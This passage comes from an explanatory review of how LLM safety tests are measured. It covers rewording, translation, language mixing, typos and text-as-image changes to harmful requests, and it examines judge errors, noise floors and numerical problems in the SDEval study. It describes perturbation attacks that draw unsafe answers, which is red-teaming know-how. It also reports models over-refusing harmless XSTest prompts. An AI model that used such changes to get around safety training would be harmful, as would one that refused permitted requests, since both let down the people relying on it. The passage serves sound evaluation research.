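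The researchers also calculated how much of the union a tester would find with fewer wordings. One wording picked at random from the five found 53% of it on average, from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two found 73%, three 85% and four 93%. All five find 100% by definition, so these figures describe how much the five wordings overlap. They do not show that three wordings are enough in general, since a sixth might expose requests that none of the five did.

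### Why a union grows

A request stays in the union once any wording of it has received an unsafe answer, so adding a wording either raises the union or leaves it unchanged, even if that wording is safer than the others. In the ten-request example, the mixed-language wording has the lowest unsafe-answer rate of the three but raises the union from 30% to 40%. A union over five wordings is therefore not comparable with one over twenty. The same problem affects tests that repeatedly apply random edits to a prompt until one produces an unsafe answer.

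Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found comparisons of this kind in published safety research on text-only models. In one study, a method counted as successful on a request if the most harmful-looking of 392 answers passed the judge, while its rival had a single answer per request. If each answer independently has probability $p$ of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in $K$ tries is

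$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p$ = 1% and 392 tries, this comes to 98%. The method with more tries could score much higher without being any better per try.

The formula also gives a benchmark for rewording studies. If unsafe answers occurred independently across the five wordings, the share of requests that got an unsafe answer in at least one wording would be $1 - \prod_j (1 - U_j)$. For the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, this would be between 26% and 58%, but the observed shares were between 12% and 28%. For DeepSeek-V3, the expected share was 58% and the observed share was 25.1%. The failures overlap, so a request that gets an unsafe answer in one wording is more likely than average to get one in another.

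Random variation can also produce this overlap, which the researchers take as evidence that the union is not just a product of drawing five answers instead of one. For example, a model might always answer 90% of requests safely and have a 50% chance of answering the other 10% unsafely each time, regardless of wording. Each wording would then have an unsafe rate of about 5%. Five independent draws at that rate would give a union of 22.6%, but the actual union would be 9.7%, because only the borderline 10% of requests can ever enter it. A low union therefore cannot rule out chance, and the tester has to repeat a single wording to do so.

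### Repeating one wording

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. Even at temperature 0, where it should always pick the most probable token, small differences in hardware arithmetic can change the text. Some labels may therefore change when the tester repeats the same prompt, and the rate at which they do is the noise floor. A union over five wordings will include these changes, and the tester may mistake them for effects of the wording.

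Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of all 370 requests five times, at temperature 0, to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording of the answers often varied, including in 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats, but none of the 370 safety labels flipped for either model. With a sample of this size, the true rate of new exposure from repetition could still be as high as 1%. The two models' rates under rewording were 9.2% and 6.2%, so chance variation in their answers explains very little of the new exposure, which is the strongest evidence in the study that the wording of requests matters.

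The three other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has the largest new exposure, had no repeated runs, so their floor may not be zero. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful text-only requests five times at temperature 0 to four smaller models, one of which can also read images. Depending on the model, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests changed label. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

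Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial help and full compliance), which gives a label more ways to change, and counted changes in either direction. The judge also contributed, because it ran at its default temperature and sometimes gave identical answers different labels. This happened for 9 of the 154 requests with five identical answers for one model, and for 1 of 643 such requests for another.

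The kind of request probably affects stability too. Across all the temperatures Larsen tried with Llama 3.1 8B, 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of 20 answers got the same label, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. The 370 requests in the August 2026 study include no copyright category, so they may be clearer cases. A new rewording study therefore cannot assume that study's floor of zero and needs to measure the floor for its own models and requests.

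### Checking the judge

Every measure in this section depends on the judge's labels. Suppose a judge catches a share $t$ of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones. If the true unsafe rate is $\alpha$, the measured rate will on average be

$$t\alpha + f(1 - \alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look safer. In their example, both models are unsafe half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. It misses more unsafe answers from the first model and wrongly flags more safe answers from the second, so the measured unsafe rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second.

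False alarms inflate a union more than a single rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, a single rate rises by at most two points. But if the errors are independent, a request that gets five safe answers has a $1 - 0.98^5$, or 9.6%, chance of at least one false flag, which puts it in the union. This is as large as the new exposure in the August 2026 study, so a rewording study needs a very accurate judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* about any test that selects among many answers.

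Their results for translated requests to text-only models also show how inaccurate a crude judge can be. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe, gave an unsafe rate of 96.0%, while a language model with a detailed scoring guide gave 2.7%. In 31 of 50 answers that the researchers reviewed, the tested model had only translated the request back into English. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite error with a keyword detector, which labelled fewer than 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the harmful ones.

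Zhou and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for their actual results. Its developer, Anthropic, made none of the tested models, which guards against a judge favouring answers that resemble its own. The judge saw the original harmful request next to each answer and decided separately whether the answer was a refusal and whether it gave practical help with the harm. A human annotator labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's labels. Agreement on unsafe answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.86 overall, with 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed-language items. The separate figures matter because a judge that was weaker on Chinese could make the models seem to respond differently to different wordings when they did not.

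The researchers also had GPT-4o, one of the tested models, label 250 answers as a cross-check. The two judges labelled 21 and 19 answers unsafe, but their reported agreement of 95.2% means that they disagreed on 12 answers, so they can have agreed on only 14 of the unsafe ones. These disagreements nearly cancel out in a rate but not in a union. Judging errors could therefore account for some of the new exposure, even though the human check is reassuring. The repeated runs give only limited protection against this, because they show that the judge was consistent on several answers to the same prompt, but it could still make different errors on answers to different wordings.

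The instructions a judge receives are another source of error. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same text-only answers under 12 versions of its instructions, all using the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of this variation came from copyright requests, for which the rate across all models moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. The August 2026 study has no copyright requests, so it should be less vulnerable, but a shift of three to five points would still be large next to a new exposure of 5.4% or 6.2%. Zhang had no human labels and so could not say which instructions were best.

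Safety classifiers can also make serious individual errors despite good averages. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), a study of text-only guard models, reports that Llama Guard 3 gave reworded refusals average safety scores of at least 0.96 out of 1. For some requests, though, a refusal's score changed by more than 0.98 when only its phrasing changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns more generally that judges fail systematically when the material differs from what they were checked on. Testers should therefore check a judge on answers to each kind of perturbation they use.

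### Checking that the request is still the same

Rewording a prompt can change what the user is asking for. If a harmful request becomes harmless, a helpful answer is the right response, and comparing it with the answer to the original doesn't show how wording alone affects safety. A judge that misses the change may also count the helpful answer as a safety failure. Intent preservation is the share of rewordings in which the user is still asking for the same thing.

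*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, grades rewordings by how much of the original content they keep, which offers a working definition of rephrasing. A level 1 rewording keeps all the entities, events and actions and changes only the words. A level 2 rewording can drop one of them, and a level 3 rewording can drop any number. For example, "A nurse cycles to the hospital before dawn" could become "Before sunrise, a nurse rides a bike to the hospital" at level 1 and "A nurse cycles before dawn" at level 2. This scheme is not quite enough for requests, because "How do people bake bread?" and "Why do people bake bread?" share the same people, action and object but call for different answers.

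Zhou and colleagues had their judge compare each rewording with its original, and it rated the intent as preserved in 91.9% of paraphrases, 93.8% of Chinese translations, 94.1% of mixed-language versions and 82.4% of indirect questions. Automatic paraphrasing evidently gets roughly one item in ten wrong, since Mizrahi and colleagues found similar rates when people checked instructions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had reworded. About 90% were correct for one benchmark and 84% for another.

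The low figure for indirect questions helps explain their low unsafe rates. Some of these questions had become abstract, with little harm left in them, so models looked safer partly because the test had become easier.

The researchers recalculated the unions using only the rewordings that passed the check, to see whether altered requests had inflated them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's union fell from 27.8% to 25.9%, while those of GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change, so altered requests contributed little. However, the same judge rated both the intent and the answers, so misunderstanding a request could affect both labels.

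### Adding harmless prompts

When rewording turns some safe answers into unsafe ones, it may be weakening the model's safety training in particular, or the model may be inconsistent about everything. Rewording harmless prompts can help distinguish these explanations. If rewording specifically weakened refusals, it should not also make the model refuse harmless requests.

XSTest and OR-Bench, two text-only benchmarks, contain harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, because models almost never refuse ordinary harmless questions. According to *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones, and its safe prompts include figures of speech and words with two meanings. A harder part of OR-Bench contains the prompts closest to the line between answering and refusing.

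Zhou and colleagues found that the same rewordings also made models refuse some harmless requests. Of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the share that a model answered in the original wording but refused in another was 6.0% for both GPT models, 10.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18.0% for DeepSeek-V3. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these shares were well above their new exposure on harmful requests, which was 5.4% and 6.2%.

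This fits a general instability in the decision to refuse better than a one-way loss of safety. The comparison is rough because the harmful and harmless prompts cover different topics and the XSTest prompts are borderline by design. The repeated runs covered only the harmful requests, so chance could explain more of the new refusals. A cleaner test would match each harmful request with a harmless one of similar vocabulary and structure.

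Over-refusal research has found the same inconsistency. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) groups 10,000 prompts into clusters of close paraphrases and finds that text-only models accept one phrasing and reject another with the same meaning. A model's overall rate of false refusals does not show this inconsistency. Stricter models were not always less consistent. In the August 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused some wordings but not others for 38.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and between 15% and 18% for the GPT models.

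### How far the August 2026 results extend

The study covers only English and Chinese, and each conversation is a single message. Three of the four rewordings use the same translation software, so they may share its quirks and overlap more than independent rewordings would. The indirect questions do not use that software, yet they alone added 1.1 to 4.6 points of new exposure for the three models with published figures. This suggests that the software is not the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that 185 answers labelled by a single annotator are limited evidence for validating a judge that labelled more than 9,000.

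The study used temperature 0, whereas commercial chatbots usually run with some randomness. The researchers expect a higher temperature to expose more requests that can draw unsafe answers, and results from an older text-only model support this. When Chouldechova and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 2, the rate of unsafe single answers stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 49 tries rose. Keeping the temperature at 0 isolates the effect of wording. To estimate what users will encounter, a tester should use the chatbot's normal setting, send every wording several times, and compare the results with an equal number of repeats of the original.

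## The SDEval study, which compares six text changes

Unlike the August 2026 study, which used only text, *SDEval* by Wang and colleagues changed prompts that come with a picture. For one multimodal model, it reports a separate result for each of six text changes, so readers can compare synonyms, misspellings, mixed languages and a reasoning cue on the same questions.

### How SDEval changes and grades a test item

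A test item is a pair $P = (T, I)$ of a text and an image, and SDEval turns it into a new pair

$$P' = \mathfrak{D}(P) = (T', I')$$

where $\mathfrak{D}$ is the set of available changes. These can alter the text, the image or both. An AI validator then compares the new pair with the old one and filters it out if the meaning has changed. The model under test answers the new pair at temperature 0, and a scorer grades the answer.

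GPT-4o writes the misspellings, the mixed-language versions and the added descriptions, and it checks newly generated images. It is also one of the 17 models that Wang and colleagues tested, and it may process prompts it wrote more easily than other models do. *MLLMGuard* (2024), the paper behind one of the study's two safety benchmarks, criticises the similar practice of using GPT-4V as a judge while also testing it, finding that GPT-4V tends to favour its own responses. It is unclear whether this kind of bias affects SDEval, because the main text does not name the scorer.

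The validator is a sensible precaution, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many items it rejected or any human check of the items it passed. In the August 2026 study, between 6% and 18% of the rewordings changed the intent, depending on the method. SDEval's own example of word replacement also changes the meaning. It replaces "religious group" with "faith-based organization", which is close enough, but it turns a terrorist attack into a "violent incident", which need not involve terrorism.

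### The six text changes

The examples below show how the changes might alter a harmless question sent with a photograph of a bicycle, "How can I stop this bike from squeaking?"

| Change | How it works | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | A language model replaces at most five words with synonyms or words that fit the context | How can I prevent this bicycle from creaking? |
| Paraphrase | The sentence gets a new structure but keeps its core question | What would make the squeaking noise from this bike go away? |
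| Added descriptions | GPT-4o puts a caption of the image before the question, or unrelated text after it | The photo shows a red bike against a wall. How can I stop this bike from squeaking? |
| Typos | GPT-4o alters each word by repeating letters, misspelling it or using wrong characters | Hoow cna I st0p thiss bkie frmo squeeaking? |
| Language mixing | GPT-4o rewrites the question in a combination of Chinese, English, Russian, French, Japanese and Korean | How can I empêcher этот велосипед de 吱吱作响? |
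| Chain of thought | The researchers add "answer step by step" | How can I stop this bike from squeaking? Answer step by step. |

Wang and colleagues chose word replacement because some safety filters look for keywords, as the imaginary keyword matcher does. But the five-word limit is high for a short question, where five words can carry all the meaning and replacing them could change it substantially.

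Added descriptions are of two kinds, which could have opposite effects. Unrelated text after the question can only distract the model. A caption before the question describes the picture, so the model may read about something dangerous that it had overlooked in the picture. Wang and colleagues expected both kinds to distract the model and published a single combined score, so a small overall effect could hide two larger, opposite ones.

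Like the added descriptions, the reasoning cue leaves the original question intact. It concerns only how the model should answer, so it should not change what the user is asking for. The researchers call it chain-of-thought injection, but they do not supply any reasoning themselves.

### Attack success degree and perfect answer rate

MLLMGuard has questions in English and Chinese about privacy, bias, toxicity, truthfulness and legality. In most of these areas, an answer gets a label $s_i$ from 0, for a safe and responsible answer, to 3, for the most harmful kind. For $N$ answers, the two scores are

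$$\text{ASD} = \frac{100}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{PAR} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = 0]$$

The attack success degree (ASD) is the average label as a percentage of the worst possible label, so lower is safer. The perfect answer rate (PAR) is the percentage of answers labelled 0, so higher is safer.

Suppose ten answers get the labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Four are perfect, so the perfect answer rate is 40%. The labels add up to 9 out of a possible 30, so attack success is 30%. If one perfect answer changes from 0 to 1 and the worst answer improves from 3 to 2, the perfect answer rate drops to 30% but attack success stays at 30%.

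Neither score measures how often a model responds unsafely, and a low perfect answer rate can look alarming even when most of the faults are mild. When Wang and colleagues changed the prompts, GPT-4o answered only 11.53% of the toxicity questions perfectly. Its attack success on the toxicity questions was 31.80%, so its imperfect answers had an average label of about 1.1. At least nine in ten of them must have had label 1, the mildest fault on the scale.

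The truthfulness questions have yes/no answers and test whether a model describes things that are not there, or changes its answer when the input is disturbed. These weaknesses have little to do with recognising harmful content, but truthfulness still makes up a fifth of each overall score because Wang and colleagues take a plain average over the five areas.

The two scores also do not measure whether the model understood the question, so testers cannot use them to detect safety by failure. *MME-Safety* (2026), a newer multimodal benchmark, has separate rates for relevant answers, harmful answers, refusals and answers that identify the risk. Scores like these would help testers see whether typos had made a model less cautious or had only confused it.

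### What each text change did to one model

Wang and colleagues tested each change separately on several open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Yi families, but the main paper gives results only for InternVL-Chat-V1.5, from 2024. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is a third of the loss in perfect answers. Attack success would rise by that amount if every lost perfect answer got label 1 instead and nothing else changed.

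| Text change | Perfect answers | Loss in points | Attack success | Rise in points | Rise from one-step slips alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.19% | | 32.41% | | |
| Word replacement | 26.94% | 13.25 | 38.71% | 6.30 | 4.42 |
| Paraphrase | 26.07% | 14.12 | 36.68% | 4.27 | 4.71 |
| Added descriptions | 30.67% | 9.52 | 32.97% | 0.56 | 3.17 |
| Typos | 30.70% | 9.49 | 35.56% | 3.15 | 3.16 |
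| Language mixing | 32.95% | 7.24 | 33.23% | 0.82 | 2.41 |
| Chain of thought | 30.96% | 9.23 | 32.67% | 0.26 | 3.08 |

(The paper's own table puts the original attack success at 32.21%. All but one of its differences start from 32.41%, the figure printed elsewhere in the paper, so 32.21% is probably a misprint.)

Word replacement raised attack success the most. The increase was larger than one-step slips would explain, so word replacement must also have produced some worse answers. Wang and colleagues think the new words kept the model from recognising the harm. Paraphrasing reduced the number of perfect answers slightly more than word replacement did, but raised attack success less. The figures for typos almost exactly match what one-step slips would give, although other combinations of changes could produce the same totals.

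The reasoning cue gave the oddest result. About nine in every hundred answers stopped being perfect, which by itself should have raised attack success by at least three points, but the actual rise was only a quarter of a point. Some answers that were already imperfect must therefore have become less harmful, as in the ten-answer example. The cue seems to have moved answers towards the middle of the scale from both ends. Longer answers might explain this, since they have more room for both small faults and caveats, but that is a guess without the individual answers.

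Wang and colleagues conclude that the cue affects safety least because it only encourages the model to analyse the problem step by step. The cue did have the least effect on attack success, but it reduced perfect answers more than mixing as many as six languages in one question did.

The paper has no confidence intervals, but its percentages can be used to estimate the margins of error roughly. Nearly all the perfect answer rates for legality are whole multiples of 1/240, so that area probably has 240 questions. If the other four areas are about as large, and if the answers before and after a change were unrelated, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for a difference in perfect answers and 2.5 for a difference in attack success. The real margins are probably narrower, because the same questions appear in both versions.

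All six changes reduced perfect answers by more than this margin. The rises in attack success for added descriptions, language mixing and the reasoning cue do not exceed it, so these three changes may not have raised attack success at all. Added descriptions, typos and the reasoning cue each reduced perfect answers by between 9.2 and 9.6 points, so they are effectively tied in the ranking.

The scores for the original wording raise a more serious doubt. They are 32.41% and 40.19%, identical to those *MLLMGuard* reported for this model in 2024, so Wang and colleagues may have copied them instead of running the original questions again. If the earlier test used a different scorer or different settings, part of every loss could come from that difference. For example, if the new scorer were stricter, even a text change that had no effect would appear to cause a loss.

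Comparisons between the changes are more reliable, because any error in the baseline affects them all equally. Attack success was 6 points higher with word replacement than with the reasoning cue, whatever the true score for the original wording. This is the best-supported result, though it comes from a single model. The researchers report no repeated runs, so the noise floor is unknown. They also give no results for individual questions, so a reader cannot calculate a union rate.

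Changing the picture worsened results about as much as changing the text. Flipping the image, adding a border and altering its colours lowered the share of perfect answers by 3.73 points. Inserting text into the picture lowered it by 10.61, and adding an object, changing the artistic style or generating a new image each lowered it by about 14. The rise in attack success ranged from 1.32 points for inserted text to 7.00 for added objects.

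Four other changes combined text and image. Generating a new picture from a reworded prompt lowered the share of perfect answers by 15.83 points, putting a caption of an altered picture before the question lowered it by 8.54, and moving the key words into the picture lowered it by 11.65. Replacing the written request with a picture of its text caused the largest drop of all, 23.11 points, and also raised attack success by 9.55 points.

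### Seventeen models, but only two changes

For their main results, Wang and colleagues tested 17 multimodal models using only word replacement and showing the request as a picture of text, the two changes they considered most influential. The scores below therefore don't measure the effects of typos, language mixing or reasoning prompts. They also cannot separate the effect of replacing words from that of showing the request as a picture.

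| Model | Perfect answers, original | Perfect answers, changed | Attack success, original | Attack success, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.37% | 51.89% | 23.49% | 25.42% |
| o3 | 43.40% | 30.24% | 32.66% | 35.08% |
| GPT-4o | 40.38% | 24.71% | 29.22% | 32.78% |
| InternVL-3-78B | 39.04% | 21.40% | 30.04% | 39.34% |

All 17 models got worse on both scores. On average, perfect answers fell by 8.0 points and attack success rose by 4.6. Claude 4 Sonnet was the safest both before and after the changes. InternVL-3-78B lost the most perfect answers, and its attack success rose by 9.3 points, of which one-step slips would account for only about 6. GPT-4o lost nearly as many perfect answers, but its attack success rose by less than 4 points. GPT-4o therefore mostly slipped from perfect to slightly flawed answers, while InternVL-3-78B also gave more answers that were seriously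 harmful.

Wang and colleagues take these losses as a sign that models memorise safe answers without understanding what makes a request unsafe, but the scores alone cannot establish this.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 gave 26.94% perfect answers with word replacement alone and 17.08% with the request shown as a picture of text, but 29.30% in the main test, which uses both changes. The paper does not explain how the main test combines them. If each question received only one change, the score should lie between 17.08% and 26.94%. If every question received both, the two changes together lowered the score less than either did alone.

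The truthfulness scores are even harder to explain. If the percentage of perfect answers and the attack success rate cover the same answers, they cannot add up to more than 100, because only imperfect answers add to attack success and none adds more than its own share. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 has 60.78% perfect answers on truthfulness and an attack success rate of 82.11%, a total of about 143. Eight of the 17 models exceed 100 in this area, some only slightly. The researchers may have calculated truthfulness by another rule or over different answers. If not, some of these numbers must be wrong.

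This affects the headline result for InternVL-Chat-V1.5, a 9.76-point rise in attack success. *MLLMGuard* reported an attack success of 19.09% on truthfulness for the same model in 2024, compared with 82.11% in SDEval. Without truthfulness, the averages are 35.7% for the original prompts and 32.2% for the changed ones. The model's attack success therefore fell on privacy, bias, toxicity and legality together, and the entire reported rise comes from the truthfulness questions, which do not test harmful content.

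The SDEval paper also contains simpler numerical errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's five attack success scores average 33.10%, but the paper reports 31.11%. It also reports a rise of 13.71 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the model's scores differ by 10.71 points.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not reliably safer, perhaps because they understand instructions better and so follow harmful ones more readily. Their example is InternVL-3, whose versions with 9, 14 and 78 billion parameters gave 26.23%, 30.94% and 21.40% perfect answers with changed prompts. However, in both generations of Qwen, the larger model did better than the smaller one. On the study's other safety benchmark, the largest of the three InternVL-3 models was also the safest.

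### More refusals but fewer warnings

The other benchmark, *VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), has 2,241 pairs of an image and a harmless-sounding text, where only the image makes the danger clear. An answer counts as safe if the model refuses or gives a suitable warning, and the safety rate is the share of safe answers. Wang and colleagues again used word replacement and presented the request as a picture of text.

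| Model | Refusals, original to changed | Warnings, original to changed | Safety rate, original to changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.83% to 18.83% | 35.52% to 25.44% | 47.34% to 44.27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.26% to 5.89% | 34.90% to 24.05% | 38.15% to 29.94% |
| o3 | 46.18% to 43.66% | 13.21% to 11.43% | 59.39% to 55.09% |
| GPT-4o | 53.01% to 48.33% | 10.22% to 4.51% | 58.50% to 52.83% |

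The text changes lowered Claude 4 Sonnet's safety rate by 3 points. It refused 7 points more often but gave warnings 10 points less often, so a tester who counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that the changes had made it safer. Across the 17 models, refusals rose in 10 and warnings fell in 16.

The shift matters because a warning is better evidence of recognition than a refusal. A model that warns about a danger which only the picture reveals has probably recognised it, but a model may refuse simply because an image is full of text. Claude's extra refusals could mean that it recognised the same dangers and responded more strongly, or that it understood less and became more cautious. Totals cannot distinguish between these explanations, but comparing its two answers to each item might.

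The text of the paper describes Claude 4 Sonnet as the safest model on VLSBench, but the table ranks both o3 and GPT-4o above it. This mistake appears in both the preprint and the published version.

GPT-4o's original refusals and warnings add up to 63.23%, but the printed total is 58.50%. If 63.23% is right, its safety rate fell by about 10 points instead of 6. Another row looks like a copying error. The figures 2.23%, 11.56% and 13.79% appear as the original result for both Qwen2-VL-72B and InternVL-3-78B, and as the changed result for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Three models are very unlikely to match this exactly by chance.

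The baselines raise the same doubt as before. SDEval's original safety rates for the two LLaVA models exactly match those of Hu and colleagues, but its rate for GPT-4o is 58.50%, far above the 21.43% they reported. Different versions of GPT-4o or different judges could explain this gap, which is about six times the effect that Wang and colleagues measured for the model.

### Is safety less stable than ability?

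Wang and colleagues applied the same two changes to two capability benchmarks: MMVet, which asks open-ended questions about images, and MMBench, which is multiple-choice. All 17 models lost accuracy, by an average of 3.0 points on MMVet and 2.4 on MMBench. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, fell from 65.4% to 63.5% on MMVet and from 86.8% to 83.6% on MMBench. The researchers then combined each model's results, weighted by benchmark size, into one safety score and one capability score. They conclude that most models are less stable in safety than in capability.

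The conclusion may be right, but it depends heavily on the choice of measure. Perfect answers on MLLMGuard fell by 8.0 points on average, well over twice the loss on either capability test. The safety rate on VLSBench fell by only 3.3 points, about the same as accuracy on MMVet.

A one-point drop means something different on each of these scales. The perfect answer rate should be more sensitive to almost any disturbance than multiple-choice accuracy, because one small fault stops an answer from being perfect, while a multiple-choice answer remains correct however badly the model explains it. On VLSBench, many models start with scores too low to fall by many points. LLaVA-V1.5-7B fell only 3.3 points, from 6.60% to 3.30%, but lost half of its safe answers. Its drop on MMBench, from 66.5% to 64.0%, was nearly as large in points but amounted to only one in 27 of its correct answers.

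The benchmarks also contain different questions, and a change may alter some kinds of question more than others. Replacing five words in a question about the colour of a car is unlikely to change it much, while a question about a sensitive topic may depend on its exact words. The researchers could have used matched harmful and harmless questions to compare how often a safe answer becomes unsafe with how often a correct answer becomes wrong.

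## Misspellings and other character-level changes

A character-level change edits, inserts, deletes or repeats single characters. Its effect on the model's input depends partly on how the tokenizer splits the altered word. SDEval's typos raised attack success by about three points for one model, but that figure doesn't show how heavily the text was misspelled or why the typos had an effect.

### One extra letter

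In the harmless question "When does the school assembly start?", the model receives "assembly" as a single token if the tokenizer's list contains that word. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), a study of rarely used tokens, an extra "s" makes it "asssembly", which the tokenizer splits into "ass" and "sembly". The model then receives a common word with an unrelated meaning, followed by a token so rare in training that the model may have learnt little about it.

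Some typos do less damage. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), a study of an older text-only model, the tokenizer already splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and an extra "s" at the end only adds a third piece. *TokSuite* (2025) reports more generally that tokenizers which keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces. Larger text-only models cope better, according to *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024), but typos still affect them.

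A typo changes both the letters in a word and how the tokenizer splits it. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) separates these effects by comparing typos with correctly spelled prompts split into different tokens. The study uses harmless tasks such as mathematics and programming. In a safety test, if a model refused a request with the usual tokenization but complied when only the tokenization changed, spelling could not be the cause.

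### Random edits and human-like typos

A program that replaces four characters at random might turn the assembly question into "When doeq the school assemb7y start, and can pa!ents bring a small picnix along?" Someone typing in a hurry would more likely write "When does teh school asembly start, and can parnets bring a smal picnic along?" *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares typos designed to resemble human errors with cruder artificial ones and finds that models are not equally robust to both, so a result for one kind may not hold for the other.

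Wang and colleagues use typos in SDEval to imitate people who deliberately misspell words to get past a filter. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that linguistic definitions usually treat misspellings as mistakes, which excludes deliberate ones. A test of how models respond to accidental typos needs different typos from a test of evasion.

Wang and colleagues assume that their typos do not change the meaning, which is usually but not always true. *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift* (2022) gives the example caption "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples", in which one random replacement turns "filled" into "fillet", a real word. In Arabic, a missing dot can turn one word into another. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centred language model, describes two sets of training examples prepared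 with this problem in mind. The first has 5,131 altered questions, many with typos or mixed dialects, whose intent is still recoverable, and the model should answer what the user meant. The second has 20,000 examples with misspellings that could be corrected in more than one way, and the model should ask for clarification if a guess could mislead. Only the first set was used in the final training run. Misspellings of the second kind can mislead safety testers because they can give a harmful request a harmless reading.

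### How many characters to change

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, define the strength of a perturbation as a proportion $p$ of the prompt's characters. For a prompt of $L$ characters, the number of changes is

$$m = \lfloor pL \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The assembly question has 80 characters, so at $p$ = 0.05 it gets 4 changes.

The alternative, making the same number of changes in every prompt, damages short prompts far more than long ones. The table shows the chance that at least one change lands in an eight-letter word such as "assembly" if the program picks different positions at random.

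| Length of prompt | With four changes | With 5% of characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 characters | 91% | 0% (no changes) |
| 80 characters | 35% | 35% (4 changes) |
| 400 characters | 8% | 34% (20 changes) |

Changing a fixed proportion of characters makes the word about equally likely to be altered in the two longer prompts. But because of the rounding, a prompt with fewer than 20 characters ("Is the assembly on?" has 19) stays unchanged, and a careless tester would count it as evidence that the model withstands typos. Short questions can also be a problem when they do change. *Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (2025), a study of multimodal models, used no text perturbations on a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture, because altering the object's name could change the question.

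The same value of $p$ can also produce different amounts of change. In the 2022 image-text benchmark, $p$ is the probability of changing each character, so at 0.05 the assembly question would get four changes on average and occasionally none. In the retokenization study, $p$ controls how many tokens get a typo, so a 16-token question would average less than one typo at 0.05. Wang and colleagues report no strength for SDEval, but their method alters every word. Changing just one character in each of the assembly question's 14 words would affect 17.5% of its characters, more than three times as many as at $p$ = 0.05. A model could easily withstand the lighter test and fail the heavier one, so a typo result means little unless the tester reports the strength and how it was measured.

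### Twenty-five variants of each request

Vega and colleagues tested 17 open text-only models on the 450 harmful requests in an early version of SORRY-Bench. They made 25 random variants of each request for each of six types of change, at $p$ = 0.05. Three types edited, inserted or deleted characters throughout the request. The other three added one string of random characters at the start, the end or a random point. The models ran at temperature 0, and SORRY-Bench's own judge compared every answer with the original request.

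If one unsafe answer in 25 were enough to count a request as failed, the result would be a union rate, which false alarms inflate. Vega and colleagues therefore set a threshold $\gamma$. With $c_{ij}$ equal to 1 if the judge says that the answer to variant $j$ of request $i$ complies, the request counts as failed when

$$\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25} c_{ij} > \gamma$$

To choose $\gamma$, three of the researchers labelled 1,220 sets of 25 answers by hand, with one person per set judging whether any answer complied. For each type of change, they chose the threshold that minimised the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. For random edits this was 0.08, so at least three of the 25 answers had to comply. Compared with a threshold of zero, it cut false alarms from 19.7% to 4.9% but raised missed failures from 0% to 10.2%. These error rates are probably a little too low, because the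 researchers used the same labels to choose the threshold and to evaluate it.

The most effective type of change for each model raised the failure rate by roughly 11 to 21 percentage points in the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. Changes scattered through the request had more effect than inserted strings. Scattered changes raised the rate by an average of 12.1 points for Llama 3 8B and 19.1 for Qwen 2 7B, compared with 1.8 and 9.8 for inserted strings. Increasing $p$ to 0.1 tended to strengthen the effect of scattered changes but made little difference for strings. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that urged the models to be safe lowered the failure rates, but misspellings still raised them.

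Those gains come from comparing 25 attempts with altered wording to one attempt with the original, which yields only a single answer at temperature 0. Vega and colleagues also ran the models at higher temperatures, where they could sample 25 answers to the original. The table shows the average gain for the three types of scattered change.

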